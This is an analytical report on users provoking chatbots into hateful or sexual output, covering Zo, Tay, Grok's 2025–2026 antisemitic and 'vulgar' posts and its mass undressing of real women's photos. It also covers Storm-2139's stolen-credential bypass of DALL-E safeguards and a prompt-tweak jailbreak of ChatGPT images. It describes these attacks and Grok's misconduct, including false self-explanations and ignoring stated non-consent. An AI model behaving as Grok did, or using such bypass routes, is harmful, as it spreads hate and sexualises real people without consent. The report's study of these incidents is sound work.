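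Even if everyone answered honestly, the sample would be too small to settle the matter. Suppose the survey had asked whether people wanted material to use against somebody, and all 231 had said no. The true share among people like them could still be as high as 1.3%, because a sample of this size would miss a group that large about one time in 20 (0.987^231 ≈ 0.05). That would be about one regular user in 300, which is a lot of people when a third of British adults use chatbots every week.

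Many of the 28 people Inie and colleagues interviewed mentioned not only curiosity and fun but also worry about what the technology might do if nobody exposed its weaknesses. Some jailbroke models for a living or hoped to. Others enjoyed the attention, and one had reached about 100,000 people with a tweet of ChatGPT retelling a rap song in the style of Chaucer. Several treated jailbreaking as a game with a set goal, such as getting the model to recommend cannibalism or explain how to raise the dead. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) also found testing and play in chats with a social chatbot that users in Korea had shared on a forum. Some of these users also tried to draw the chatbot into sexual talk.

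A few of the interviewees found toxic output acceptable as long as only they saw it. One argued that it is no big deal if a private chatbot writes something rude and only the person who provoked it sees the result. The same person thought it wrong to trick a social media bot into insulting other people, which amounts to trolling them through the bot. Another thought it hardly mattered whether a model would write racist things, because people are "either going to be racist or not racist". That person was bothered instead that a developer had tried to stop its model from doing something and failed.

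These motives are believable, but the sample couldn't have revealed many others because it consisted of active posters and people they had recommended. People who use jailbreaks to harass someone don't usually post their methods under their own names and then agree to video interviews. Inie and colleagues also defined the activity as non-malicious, partly because the participants described it that way, while acknowledging that nobody was likely to confess to a crime.

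### Trolls, manipulators and ragers

Microsoft's chatbot Zo is older than any of these systems, but its records have the advantage that researchers could read each person's complete history with it. Zo was available on Facebook Messenger and other messaging services from late 2016 to early 2019. Its persona was a hip 21-year-old woman, and it drew many of its replies from an index of more than 80 million exchanges taken from public forums. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) analyzed the logs of 2,000 of Zo's roughly one million users. At least three judges read each log and picked that person's main motive.

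About a quarter had barely tried Zo. The others divided as follows:

| Main motive | Share | What these users did |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 31% | Chatted, argued or practiced English |
| Testing | 17% | Tried out what Zo could do |
| Trolling | 16% | Tried to make Zo write something offensive |
| Skills | 12% | Played games or used Zo's tools |
| Adult | 10% | Sought sexual or romantic talk |
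| Companionship | 9% | Looked for friendship, comfort or advice |
| Abuse | 4% | Insulted Zo or tried to dominate it |

The sample was chosen to balance light and heavy users and four messaging services, so these shares aren't those of the full million. Some users refused to believe that Zo was a bot, so not everyone who abused it was knowingly using a chatbot.

Ordinary trolls wanted an offensive reply to post to embarrass Microsoft. They tried topics such as race and drugs until Zo engaged with one, then pushed for the most offensive reply they could get. Brinkman and Grudin classed "alt-right" trolls separately. These users were delighted when Zo seemed racist and disgusted when it seemed liberal, and they threatened to publish the personal details of Microsoft's staff.

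Trolls also worked together. More than 900 people, organized through the forums 4chan and 8chan, once sent Microsoft's chatbot Zo almost 200,000 messages in six days. The company's monitors noticed the attack when users' messages suddenly began to mention Tay, an earlier chatbot that Microsoft had withdrawn because of trolls. They fought it off by blocking each new line of questioning. Staff had also joined the trolls' forums to learn what they were planning.

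Some trolls used Zo to harm people outside the chat. When they found that it offered a helpline to users who mentioned suicide, they faked distress to send the emergency services out on false alarms. Microsoft had to withdraw the feature.

The abusive users wanted something from Zo itself. Some wanted a fight and took offense easily. "Ragers" often just cursed, without any conversation. "Manipulators" began like ordinary chatters, then tried to break Zo down, for example by insisting that it call them master. A few of the manipulators were among the most devoted users in the study. They came back daily, built up elaborate stories and noticed when engineers had changed something. None of them was trying to obtain propaganda or a fake nude. Experiments would be needed to find out whether such people would have held back with a human, since the logs contain no comparison.

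### What a refusal does

In the LMSYS conversations, users often left after the model refused a toxic request. Schneider and colleagues found that this partly explains why toxicity tended to be high at the start of a conversation and lower later. The logs don't show whether those people gave up or opened another chatbot. The British survey suggests that many people persist at least once. Both findings can be true, because a person can give up after most refusals and still remember one that they argued with.

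Some users get angry after a chatbot apologises or refuses. Zeng and colleagues checked users' messages against a lexicon that covers insults, demands and jailbreaks. It matched only 3.16% of the messages that followed an apology, compared with 1.66% of other messages. The odds of a match also roughly doubled after a refusal. Some of the matches were just further attempts at the request. The apologies didn't necessarily cause the anger either, because difficult requests may produce both.

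Zo's team had a stronger measure than refusing, which was a timeout during which the chatbot stopped answering. Brinkman and Grudin report that the timeout usually made ragers angrier and that they kept cursing whether or not Zo replied. Users who wanted sexual talk often worked the blocked messages into their role-play, treating Zo as a character who is cold at first and warms up later. The timeout ended by itself, so neither group lost much by it.

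Counting blocked messages is a poor way to find the users with the worst intentions. Ragers and people seeking sexual talk set off the most blocks, while trolls set off fewer because they made an effort to learn what Zo would block and word their messages to avoid it.

### Telling the curious from the rest

There is fairly good evidence that most people who try to get past refusals are curious or playing, but much weaker evidence that this is true of people who ask for hateful text. The survey had no questions about such text, the interviewees were enthusiasts, and the LMSYS logs don't show what users did after the model's last reply. A request for a racist joke reads the same whether the user wants to test the model, laugh at the joke or send it to a colleague. Some of Inie and colleagues' interviewees looked for slurs to expose the risk, so even a persistent search for hateful output doesn't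 prove hateful intent.

A longer record helps only somewhat in judging a person's motive. Brinkman and Grudin's judges had every message a person had sent to Zo, but the first three agreed on that person's main motive only 20% of the time. Brinkman and Grudin then added more judges, up to seven in total, and reached a decision for 93% of users. The judges disagreed most about testing. Trolls were also hard to classify, because many of them behaved like testers or friendly chatters while they looked for a weakness.

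Staff who review accounts at a chatbot company face much the same problem. A request that names no real person or place may still come from someone who plans to use the material, because the user can add names later. People who plan to use toxic material are therefore easiest to identify after they have used it, from a post, a victim's complaint or a court file.

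## Tay in 2016 and Grok in 2025: public chatbots provoked into posting hate

A chatbot's replies on social media are public immediately, so a user who provokes a hateful one doesn't have to do anything more to spread it. Two chatbots became notorious this way. Microsoft's Tay lasted less than a day on Twitter in March 2016. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in July 2025 on the same network, which Musk had bought and renamed X.

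People can write that Hitler was right without a chatbot, so the text itself gives them almost nothing new. They benefit from having a famous company's bot post it in front of an audience. A troll can use the post to embarrass the company, and a neo-Nazi can present it as a machine's agreement. Both uses depend on everyone knowing that a bot wrote it.

### Tay's first day

Microsoft launched Tay on March 23, 2016, on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. According to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), the company called Tay an experiment in "conversational understanding" and said it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Its persona was a teenage girl who wrote in a casual millennial style.

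The same day, users of /pol/, a 4chan board where trolling is common, opened a thread about Tay. Tay was soon posting Holocaust denial, abuse of women and praise for Hitler, as Meyer (2016) reported in Fortune. A news report preserved in the AI Incident Database partly attributes these posts to the /pol/ users.

Users could get such posts by dictating them or by chatting with the bot. Dictation was simpler, as CNN (2016) reported that Tay would post anything a user told it to repeat. This took no skill and wasn't a jailbreak, because there was no refusal to bypass. Bloomberg's *Microsoft takes bot ‘Tay’ offline after offensive remarks* (2016) explained that Tay began by parroting comments and then generated its own statements from all its interactions. CNN described it as essentially one central program that anyone could chat with, so language from one user could appear in a reply to another.

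If Tay repeated a slur that a user dictated, that shows only that nothing effective checked its posts before they went out, but a slur it produced in an innocent conversation would mean that trolls had changed how it responded to everyone. Press reports from the time describe both parroting and original posts, but Microsoft's public explanation didn't distinguish between them.

About 16 hours after the launch, Tay signed off with a tweet about needing sleep after so many conversations. Snopes (2016) noted that many of its more offensive tweets had disappeared by then. On Thursday a Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On Friday Peter Lee, a vice president of Microsoft's research arm, apologized in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing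 that this could happen. He blamed a vulnerability in the bot but didn't explain what it was, as the BBC's Dave Lee pointed out in *Tay*.

"Coordinated" may overstate how organized the trolls were. Users in the /pol/ threads were eager to bait Tay but showed little knowledge of how it worked, and abusing a bot that repeats whatever strangers type doesn't require a plan.

Microsoft promised not to bring Tay back until it was confident about doing so. But the bot was back online on March 30, posting rapidly until the company made its profile private. Microsoft said it had put Tay online by accident during testing. Tay's successor, Zo, also attracted trolls.

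### Grok from July 4 to July 12, 2025

Users of X summon Grok by tagging it in a post, often to ask whether a claim is true, and it replies in public. In June 2025 Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" after it stated that right-wing political violence in the United States since 2016 had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence, which was correct, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*. Musk then asked users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train the chatbot on. Users' replies included claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

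Events then moved quickly:

- On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".
- By Sunday, July 6, xAI had changed Grok's published system prompt. The new version instructed it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated.
- On Monday, July 7, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, a software update gave Grok a further set of instructions, which xAI later called a mistake.
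- On Tuesday, July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from the prompt and switched off Grok's replies on X at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time.
- On Wednesday, July 9, Musk blamed Grok's eagerness to please its users. xAI also released a new model, Grok 4, as it had already planned to.
- In the night before Saturday, July 12, xAI apologized for Grok's "horrific behavior" and published an explanation.

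Tuesday's posts began after a troll using the name Cindy Steinberg called the children killed by a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok claimed that a woman in a screenshot of a video was the person behind the account, called her a radical leftist, and remarked on her surname with a stock phrase that antisemites use about Jewish names. The identification was almost certainly wrong. NPR found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok, posted as early as 2021, and the account that Grok had tagged seemed to have no connection with the woman in the video.

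Some users asked what the remark about the surname meant, and Grok replied with a series of stereotypes about Jews. Andrew Torba, the founder of the social network Gab, posted about the replies with delight. In the comments under his post, one user asked which 20th-century figure would best "deal with this problem", and Grok named Hitler. When another asked why Hitler would be effective, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, while other users got it to write violent rape stories. Grok also began calling itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein.

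Some users tried to correct Grok. CBS News reported that Grok wrote several times that it had misidentified "Cindy Steinberg", but then continued to make antisemitic comments about her, sometimes in the same conversation.

Grok's posts about its own behavior are weak evidence, because a chatbot explains itself the same way it writes everything else, by generating a plausible reply. Grok wrote in one post that the name "MechaHitler" was pure satire. In another, it wrote that the offensive replies were an error from "an earlier model iteration", but xAI later said that the model wasn't at fault.

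### The three lines xAI blamed

xAI traced the posts to an update in software upstream of the bot, meaning a part of the system that handles a request before the language model answers it. The update accidentally appended a set of old instructions that xAI had stopped using. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and ran experiments to see which instructions mattered, including "ablations", in which they removed parts of the set and observed what changed.

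xAI blamed three instructions in Grok's prompt. The first was to tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply. The third was to reply "just like a human", keep things engaging and not repeat information already in the post.

Suppose someone tags Grok under a string of posts mocking Jews and asks what it thinks. Grok reads the thread along with its instructions. The first line of the instructions makes giving offense seem acceptable, or even desirable. The second favors a mocking reply, because that is the tone of the posts above. The third rules out a dull answer and discourages Grok from simply restating what the others have written. A reply that has to match a hateful thread without repeating it will tend to add something hateful of its own.

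xAI's description of the effects is close to this. The company found that the instructions had led Grok to ignore its "core values" in order to engage the user, to reinforce hate speech already in the thread, and to put matching earlier posts ahead of refusing. The update was live from about 11 p.m. to 3:13 p.m., or a little over 16 hours, which by coincidence is about as long as Tay lasted.

These instructions worked much like the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak, except that the operator had supplied them, so users who wanted hateful posts could ask for them directly. The old instructions also gave Grok a character to play, a "maximally based" and truth-seeking AI. "Based" is internet slang for someone who holds unfashionable opinions without apology.

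The system prompt is supposed to be a safeguard, but here it had the opposite effect. Changes to Grok's instructions had already caused problems twice that year. In February xAI found that an employee had told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball, animals and taxes, and xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt. It promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. But the instructions it blamed in July came from a code update, which a review of prompt edits wouldn't necessarily catch. xAI also described how it tests Grok before changing it, including against the kinds of people who use X, but didn't explain how this update got through.

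### Too compliant, or told to comply?

On July 9 Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated. Critics answered that no one had asked for some of the worst material. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also reported that Grok had in some cases posted antisemitic replies and Nazi references "without being prompted to do so". Users generally call up Grok by tagging it, so "without being prompted" here means that the user hadn't asked for anything hateful.

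Both descriptions fit some of the posts. The neo-Nazis who wanted Grok to recommend genocide kept prompting it until it did, and the question about a historical figure was an obvious invitation to name Hitler. But the users who asked about the surname remark were asking for an explanation, and they got antisemitism because Grok had already introduced it. No account of the episode describes anyone asking Grok to comment on the name in the first place.

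xAI's explanation accounts for some of these unsolicited posts, since a bot that copies the mood of a thread can give a hateful answer to an innocent question. It also weakens Musk's. If Grok was too compliant, one reason is that its instructions put going along with users ahead of refusing them.

xAI also blamed different instructions from the ones reporters had focused on, which were the "politically incorrect" line that xAI had deliberately added to the published prompt. The company's explanation covers only the old instructions that came back by accident. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called this "a flimsy excuse" and argued that the affair grew out of Musk's attempts to build his politics into the model.

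The timing partly supports xAI's account. The published line was in place by July 6, and the flood of antisemitic posts followed the update late on July 7. But xAI removed the published line on the same Tuesday that it switched the bot off, so the end of the outbreak doesn't show which change mattered. The company's experiments might show this, but it named the lines it blamed without publishing any results. Permitting the bot to be politically incorrect would hardly have restrained it if it had also been primed to offend.

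Good independent evidence shows that small changes to a system prompt can greatly alter Grok's behavior. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains what AI can do, told Fortune (2025) that such changes take effect quickly, without a full update of the model. The New York Times tested this, The Decoder reported. After xAI called for politically incorrect answers, Grok reversed its earlier reply on political violence and associated the left with more of it. By July 11, its answers had moved right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. The prompt's effect was limited, since answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

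In the May episode, by comparison, users were not to blame. Someone who asks what a baseball pitcher earns has done nothing to provoke a reply about South Africa. Instructions alone were enough to make Grok post an extremist talking point to people who had no interest in it.

The underlying model's contribution is harder to judge. xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", which may be true of what changed on July 7, but other models might not have behaved the same way. The experiments, as xAI described them, varied the instructions but not the model, so they could only have identified a fault in the instructions. Measuring the model's contribution would have required giving the same instructions to other models.

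Under OpenAI's rules, a model that received Grok's instructions should still refuse to recommend Hitler. Grok's safety training evidently failed to prevent that recommendation. Two experts also pointed to training data. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told NPR that developers initially train such models on unfiltered online data, and Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek that Grok's training data included posts from X, where conspiracy theories are common.

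No one has published a count of the posts that users asked for, and many of the posts are gone, so any percentage assigned to each cause would be made up. The best reading is that the instructions set off the outbreak and the model's weak refusals failed to prevent it. Users then chose many of the worst subjects and kept pushing. Their prompting does more to explain particular posts, such as the one recommending Hitler, than to explain why Grok was posting antisemitism at all.

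Screening Grok's posts before they were published might have stopped much of the hate speech, whatever its cause. On Tuesday night the Grok account announced that xAI had taken action "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests that xAI had no such check before or that it didn't work. The remedies in Saturday's explanation were all changes to the bot and its testing, and none concerned the users who had goaded it, though xAI gave "increased abusive usage" as its reason for switching Grok off.

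### Learning from users and copying a thread

Hall compared Grok with Tay because both had live access to the internet and seemed to draw on what people were posting at the time. Tay's later posts drew on its earlier conversations, so trolls could affect what it wrote to people who had never seen their messages. Grok's model, however, stayed the same throughout July 8. Each time somebody tagged it, the model read its instructions and the thread and wrote a reply that suited both.

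A few persistent users could therefore, in principle, spoil Tay for everyone. A hateful thread on X mainly affected Grok's replies in that thread, which is why trolls had to keep tagging it, but Grok's faulty instructions applied everywhere at once. Grok was easier to repair because xAI could delete those instructions, whereas Microsoft would have had to remove whatever Tay had picked up and also stop users from dictating its posts.

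Grok's ability to search the web blurred this distinction within days. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it didn't have one, so it searched the web, found the viral posts about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its answer. Nobody had taught Grok 4 this answer, but its search results now included its predecessor's posts. xAI changed the prompt so that Grok would base its answers on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of earlier versions.

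That prompt was still not cautious. xAI now told Grok not to engage directly with users who seemed to be trying to manipulate or provoke it, but still allowed it to make politically incorrect claims backed by "empirical evidence". The Decoder noted that such permissions had disappeared from Grok 3's instructions and then appeared in Grok 4's. There is no sign in the sources I have described that this permission set off another outbreak like July's, which slightly supports xAI's view that other instructions caused most of the damage. The evidence is weak, though, because the model had also changed.

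### Denial in November, "vulgar" requests in March

In November 2025 Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau had been designed for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reported that the post was still up two days later and had a million views. The Auschwitz Memorial objected publicly. The Jamaica Gleaner (2025) reported that by the end of that week Grok was apparently giving accurate answers about the camp.

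A clearer case of public provocation came in March 2026, when X users began asking Grok for "vulgar", unrestrained comments. Harris (2026), in *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*, described a Sky News analysis that found profane, racist abuse of Islam and Hinduism in Grok's public replies. Football supporters also made such requests. Grok falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 of them died, and an account with the branding of Glasgow club Celtic got it to write about the 1971 Ibrox disaster at the ground of Celtic's rivals, Rangers.

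These users only had to choose the right adjective to get round Grok's safeguards. They also wanted the reply to be public so that insults about a rival club's dead would annoy its supporters. Elliott reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend* that Grok described the Hillsborough post as an exaggerated response to a request for vulgar football banter. That description is accurate, and would have been a good reason to refuse the request.

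The March posts fit Musk's phrase "too compliant" much better than the July posts do. People asked for abuse and got it, eight months after xAI had deleted the instructions it blamed for the July posts. Another instruction may have encouraged Grok, but the simpler explanation is that the model readily writes racist abuse when asked to be vulgar. It still refused sometimes, since DIGIT reported that some other vulgar requests had gone unanswered.

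X deleted many of the posts. Reuters' *X investigating “racist and offensive” posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026) cited a Sky News report that the company's safety teams were urgently looking into them. An X representative later told British MPs that the posts were unacceptable and that the company was working on "robust guardrails", according to Sky News' *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (2026).

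### What regulators have done

The law applies more readily to public chatbots than to private ones. After the March posts, the British government said that chatbots that let users share content are covered by the Online Safety Act and must prevent illegal content, including hatred. But not all offensive content is illegal. Grok generated a reply stating that the Hillsborough post wasn't hate speech because football fans aren't a protected group.

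Ofcom, the British regulator, has been investigating X since January 12, 2026, but it opened the case because people were using Grok to make sexual images. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on October 14, lists the case as still open. Ofcom has narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and on reports and complaints, and has made no finding on Grok's hateful posts.

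In May X promised Ofcom that it would review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content faster. *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that these commitments weren't part of the Grok case. By October X had met its speed targets, but Ofcom remained concerned about how it handled such content, according to *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026). Faster reviews would get hateful Grok posts removed sooner, but wouldn't prevent Grok from writing more.

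France has gone furthest in treating Grok's posts as a possible crime. After the Auschwitz post, Paris prosecutors added Holocaust denial to an existing criminal investigation of X. In May 2026 they passed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place X, xAI and Musk under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). The suspected offenses also include complicity in spreading sexual images of children (Euronews, 2026).

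Elsewhere, Turkey quickly blocked some access to Grok after the July posts, and Poland soon announced that it would report xAI to the European Commission. The Commission's own investigation of Grok concerns sexual images and was still undecided on December 3, 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had filed three annual reports on the risks of its service, none of which assessed Grok. She argues that the law required X to include it, and doubts that regulators who can't enforce the rules for images of child abuse will enforce them for material whose illegality is easier to dispute.

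## Sexual images of real people: Storm-2139 and Grok

A chatbot helps much more with making a sexual image of a real person than with writing a hateful post, which anyone can do unaided. Few people could turn a stranger's photograph into a convincing nude by hand. Two well-documented cases show users getting such images in almost opposite ways. Members of a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used stolen access and custom software to break into an image generator. In the weeks around New Year 2026, users of xAI's Grok mostly just asked the chatbot publicly for the images they wanted.

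### Stolen access, resold

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service lets businesses use OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E, through Microsoft's cloud. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, published in February 2025, members of Storm-2139 used credentials exposed online to enter customers' accounts and altered the service to get past its safeguards. They resold the access with detailed instructions for making prohibited material, including intimate images of celebrities.

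Microsoft divides the network into creators, who wrote the software, providers, who adapted it and sold it at various prices, and users, who made the pictures. The users needed this help because the service had several safeguards. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) explains that OpenAI had removed the most explicit pictures from DALL-E's training data, taken steps to prevent realistic images of real people's faces, and filtered prompts and uploaded pictures. Microsoft had added further checks. The stolen credentials would have weakened account monitoring too, because any account Microsoft closed belonged to an innocent customer.

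The complaint alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images. It describes seven people as end users but accuses only four of them of making abusive images of celebrities. The other three, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, gained access unlawfully but don't seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules. Perhaps they only wanted to use an expensive service cheaply.

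In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation, and the case helped it identify those involved. In February 2025, it named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the names of two people in Illinois and Florida to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and was preparing to refer the matter to police in the United States and elsewhere.

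Microsoft sued over harm to itself, such as unauthorized entry to its computers, misuse of its trademarks and interference with its contracts. The celebrities in the pictures are not parties to the case, and Microsoft did not name them, to protect their privacy. Its case was strong largely because the defendants had broken into its computers. If they had used their own accounts and the model had produced the images on request, most of these claims would have been unavailable.

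The seizure and the release of the court papers in January 2025 alarmed members of the network, whose online channels Microsoft was monitoring. Members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and one mocked another for leaking his own name on programming sites. Some published the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members. One of these emails described a single service with more than 3,500 users. The sender had a motive to exaggerate, but if the number is roughly right, Microsoft sued only a tiny fraction of the people involved.

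Microsoft describes the effect as "a powerful deterrent impact". The company chose which messages to publish. They show that some members feared exposure, but not that anyone stopped making images, and fear evidently didn't stop people from publishing the lawyers' details in retaliation.

### Asking Grok in public

In late December 2025, xAI introduced a Grok image-editing feature that let X users alter photographs other people had posted. Users could do this with one click, or by replying to the post, tagging Grok and describing the change. Grok's account then posted the result publicly. SpaceDaily reported that users needed only a few plain words to have Grok remove a woman's clothes or put her in a bikini.

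On December 31, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before this and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. The feature was only days old, so Musk's posts can't explain all of this fourteenfold increase, but they did show users that the company's owner found such pictures funny.

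Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) put the peak at thousands of undressing requests an hour. The women targeted included influencers, musicians, actresses and ordinary users of X. The Guardian reported on a sample of roughly 500 posts collected by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin. Nearly three-quarters were requests to add or remove clothing in pictures of real women or minors without their consent. Some users posted requests underneath women's self-portraits, where the women were likely to see the results. Users also coached one another on wording, but the examples The Guardian described were mostly about embellishing the pictures, not getting past a refusal.

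### Where the three million comes from

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, published the best-known figures on the wave in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The center estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Its researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok's image feature made between December 29 and January 8. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as photorealistic sexualized images of people. Applying that share to all 4.6 million gives about three million. To find images of children, they used AI to pick out likely ones and then checked by hand that the person was clearly under 18. They found 101 such images, or 0.5% of the sample, which scales up to about 23,000.

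Sampling error would move the larger figure by only about 30,000 either way. It matters more for the smaller one, since the 101 images in the sample are compatible with a true total of about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle refers to "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the middle of that range. Her wording also equates sexualized images of children with child sexual abuse material. The center counted a realistic picture of anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualized, so some of the 23,000 may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

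The same definition applies to the adults. The center didn't look at the prompts or the original photographs, so the three million figure can't be read as a count of victims. It may include images of invented people, people who had agreed to the edit and people who were already wearing a bikini.

Conger and colleagues used a different method and got a lower figure. They used one AI model to find pictures of women among 525,000 images Grok posted in the first week of January and another to identify which of those were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of Grok's 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, sexualized women. A third study, by the research group AI Forensics, used 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week ending January 1. According to Computer Weekly, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people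 appeared to be women.

The three studies differ in whom they counted and how, but all found that sexualized pictures made up around half of what Grok was producing. For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which had 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. A video takes more work than a picture, but Grok probably produced more than 43,000 sexualized pictures in an average day.

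### Restrictions that applied to one account

X restricted image creation to paying users on January 8, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later it announced that Grok's account would no longer make pictures of real people in revealing clothing, such as bikinis, for any user. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

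The restrictions also didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted reports that the app was still undressing real people. X first dealt with the public replies, which had caused the outcry. Nobody outside the company can count what users make in the app, so the fall in public images doesn't prove that the total fell as much.

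Later tests and reports suggest that the problem continued, though they didn't all examine the same thing:

- Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualized images of people even when users said outright that the subjects had not consented, as The News International recounted.
- In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images that remained on the Grok platform. This is a failure to remove material, and does not by itself show that Grok was still making it.
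- In September, a report from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*.

Reuters' result is the most revealing. A photograph usually doesn't show whether the person in it has agreed to an edit, so a developer has some excuse when a model makes a mistake. That excuse doesn't apply when the user has just told the model that the person hasn't agreed.

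A developer could avoid the question of consent by having the model refuse to sexualize any photograph of a real person. That would inconvenience some people, such as adult performers editing their own pictures or shops selling swimwear. But far fewer people have a legitimate reason to undress somebody in a photograph than to quote hateful text. The rule would also be easier to apply than one for hateful text, because the model wouldn't need to judge the user's purpose. Companies therefore have less reason to tolerate weak safeguards for sexual images of real people than for hate speech.

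In a November 2026 statement, X accused people who had tried to make sexual images of minors with Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, of "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes the statement in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* and contrasts it with Musk's first reaction in January, when he laughed at the images. X's description may be true of some users who wanted explicit pictures of children, but it poorly describes the January wave, in which users typed simple requests and Grok's own account posted the results.

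Grok began refusing most bikini requests within about two weeks of the surge, which counts against X's account, because the company could have had it refuse them from the start. Vergnolle argues that the company removed the guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A small team might also explain why nobody anticipated the problem, but the company chose the team's size.

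### The same weakness in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's image safeguards were stronger than Grok's in January, but users could still get past them without much skill. In June 2026 the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British AI security company, had got ChatGPT to produce sexualized and graphically violent pictures by slightly changing a popular prompt that people used for jokes. This was a jailbreak, unlike the plain requests to Grok. Graphic Online reprinted the report as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*.

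OpenAI told the BBC that it had added safeguards against this type of prompt, according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026). According to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026), the researchers could still get disturbing pictures with small changes, and the BBC's report included a redacted image that Mindgard had made after the fix. OpenAI seems to have responded faster to publicity than to the researchers. Malwarebytes noted that Mindgard had reported the problem in May and had apparently received no reply by June 22, by which time OpenAI had answered the BBC.

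The jailbreak also worked on Grok in July, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). In October, gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) described an attack that fairly reliably got newer OpenAI and Google models to produce nude images. Mindgard warned that its method could also produce sexual deepfakes of real people, but the pictures it described showed invented people. Creating a nude image of an invented person is a different task from undressing a real person in an image, and a developer may guard against one better than the other.

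### Whom the laws and lawsuits bind

By December 2026, governments and victims had started many proceedings against very different targets. In the table below, the user is the person who asks for a picture, the developer is xAI and the platform is X. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, now owns xAI and X.

| Law or proceeding | Position in 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| British offense of creating or requesting an intimate image without consent | In force since February 6 | User |
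| Ofcom's case under the British Online Safety Act | Open since January 12 | Platform |
| British privacy regulator's investigation | Opened February 3 | Developer and platform |
| London High Court claim over Grok's output | Before the court in July | Developer |
| European Commission's case under the Digital Services Act | Open since January 26 | Platform |
| EU ban on AI "nudification" tools | Took effect in early December | Mainly developers |
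| French criminal investigation | With investigating judges since May | Developer, platform and Musk |
| US Take It Down Act | In force | Users who publish images, and platforms |
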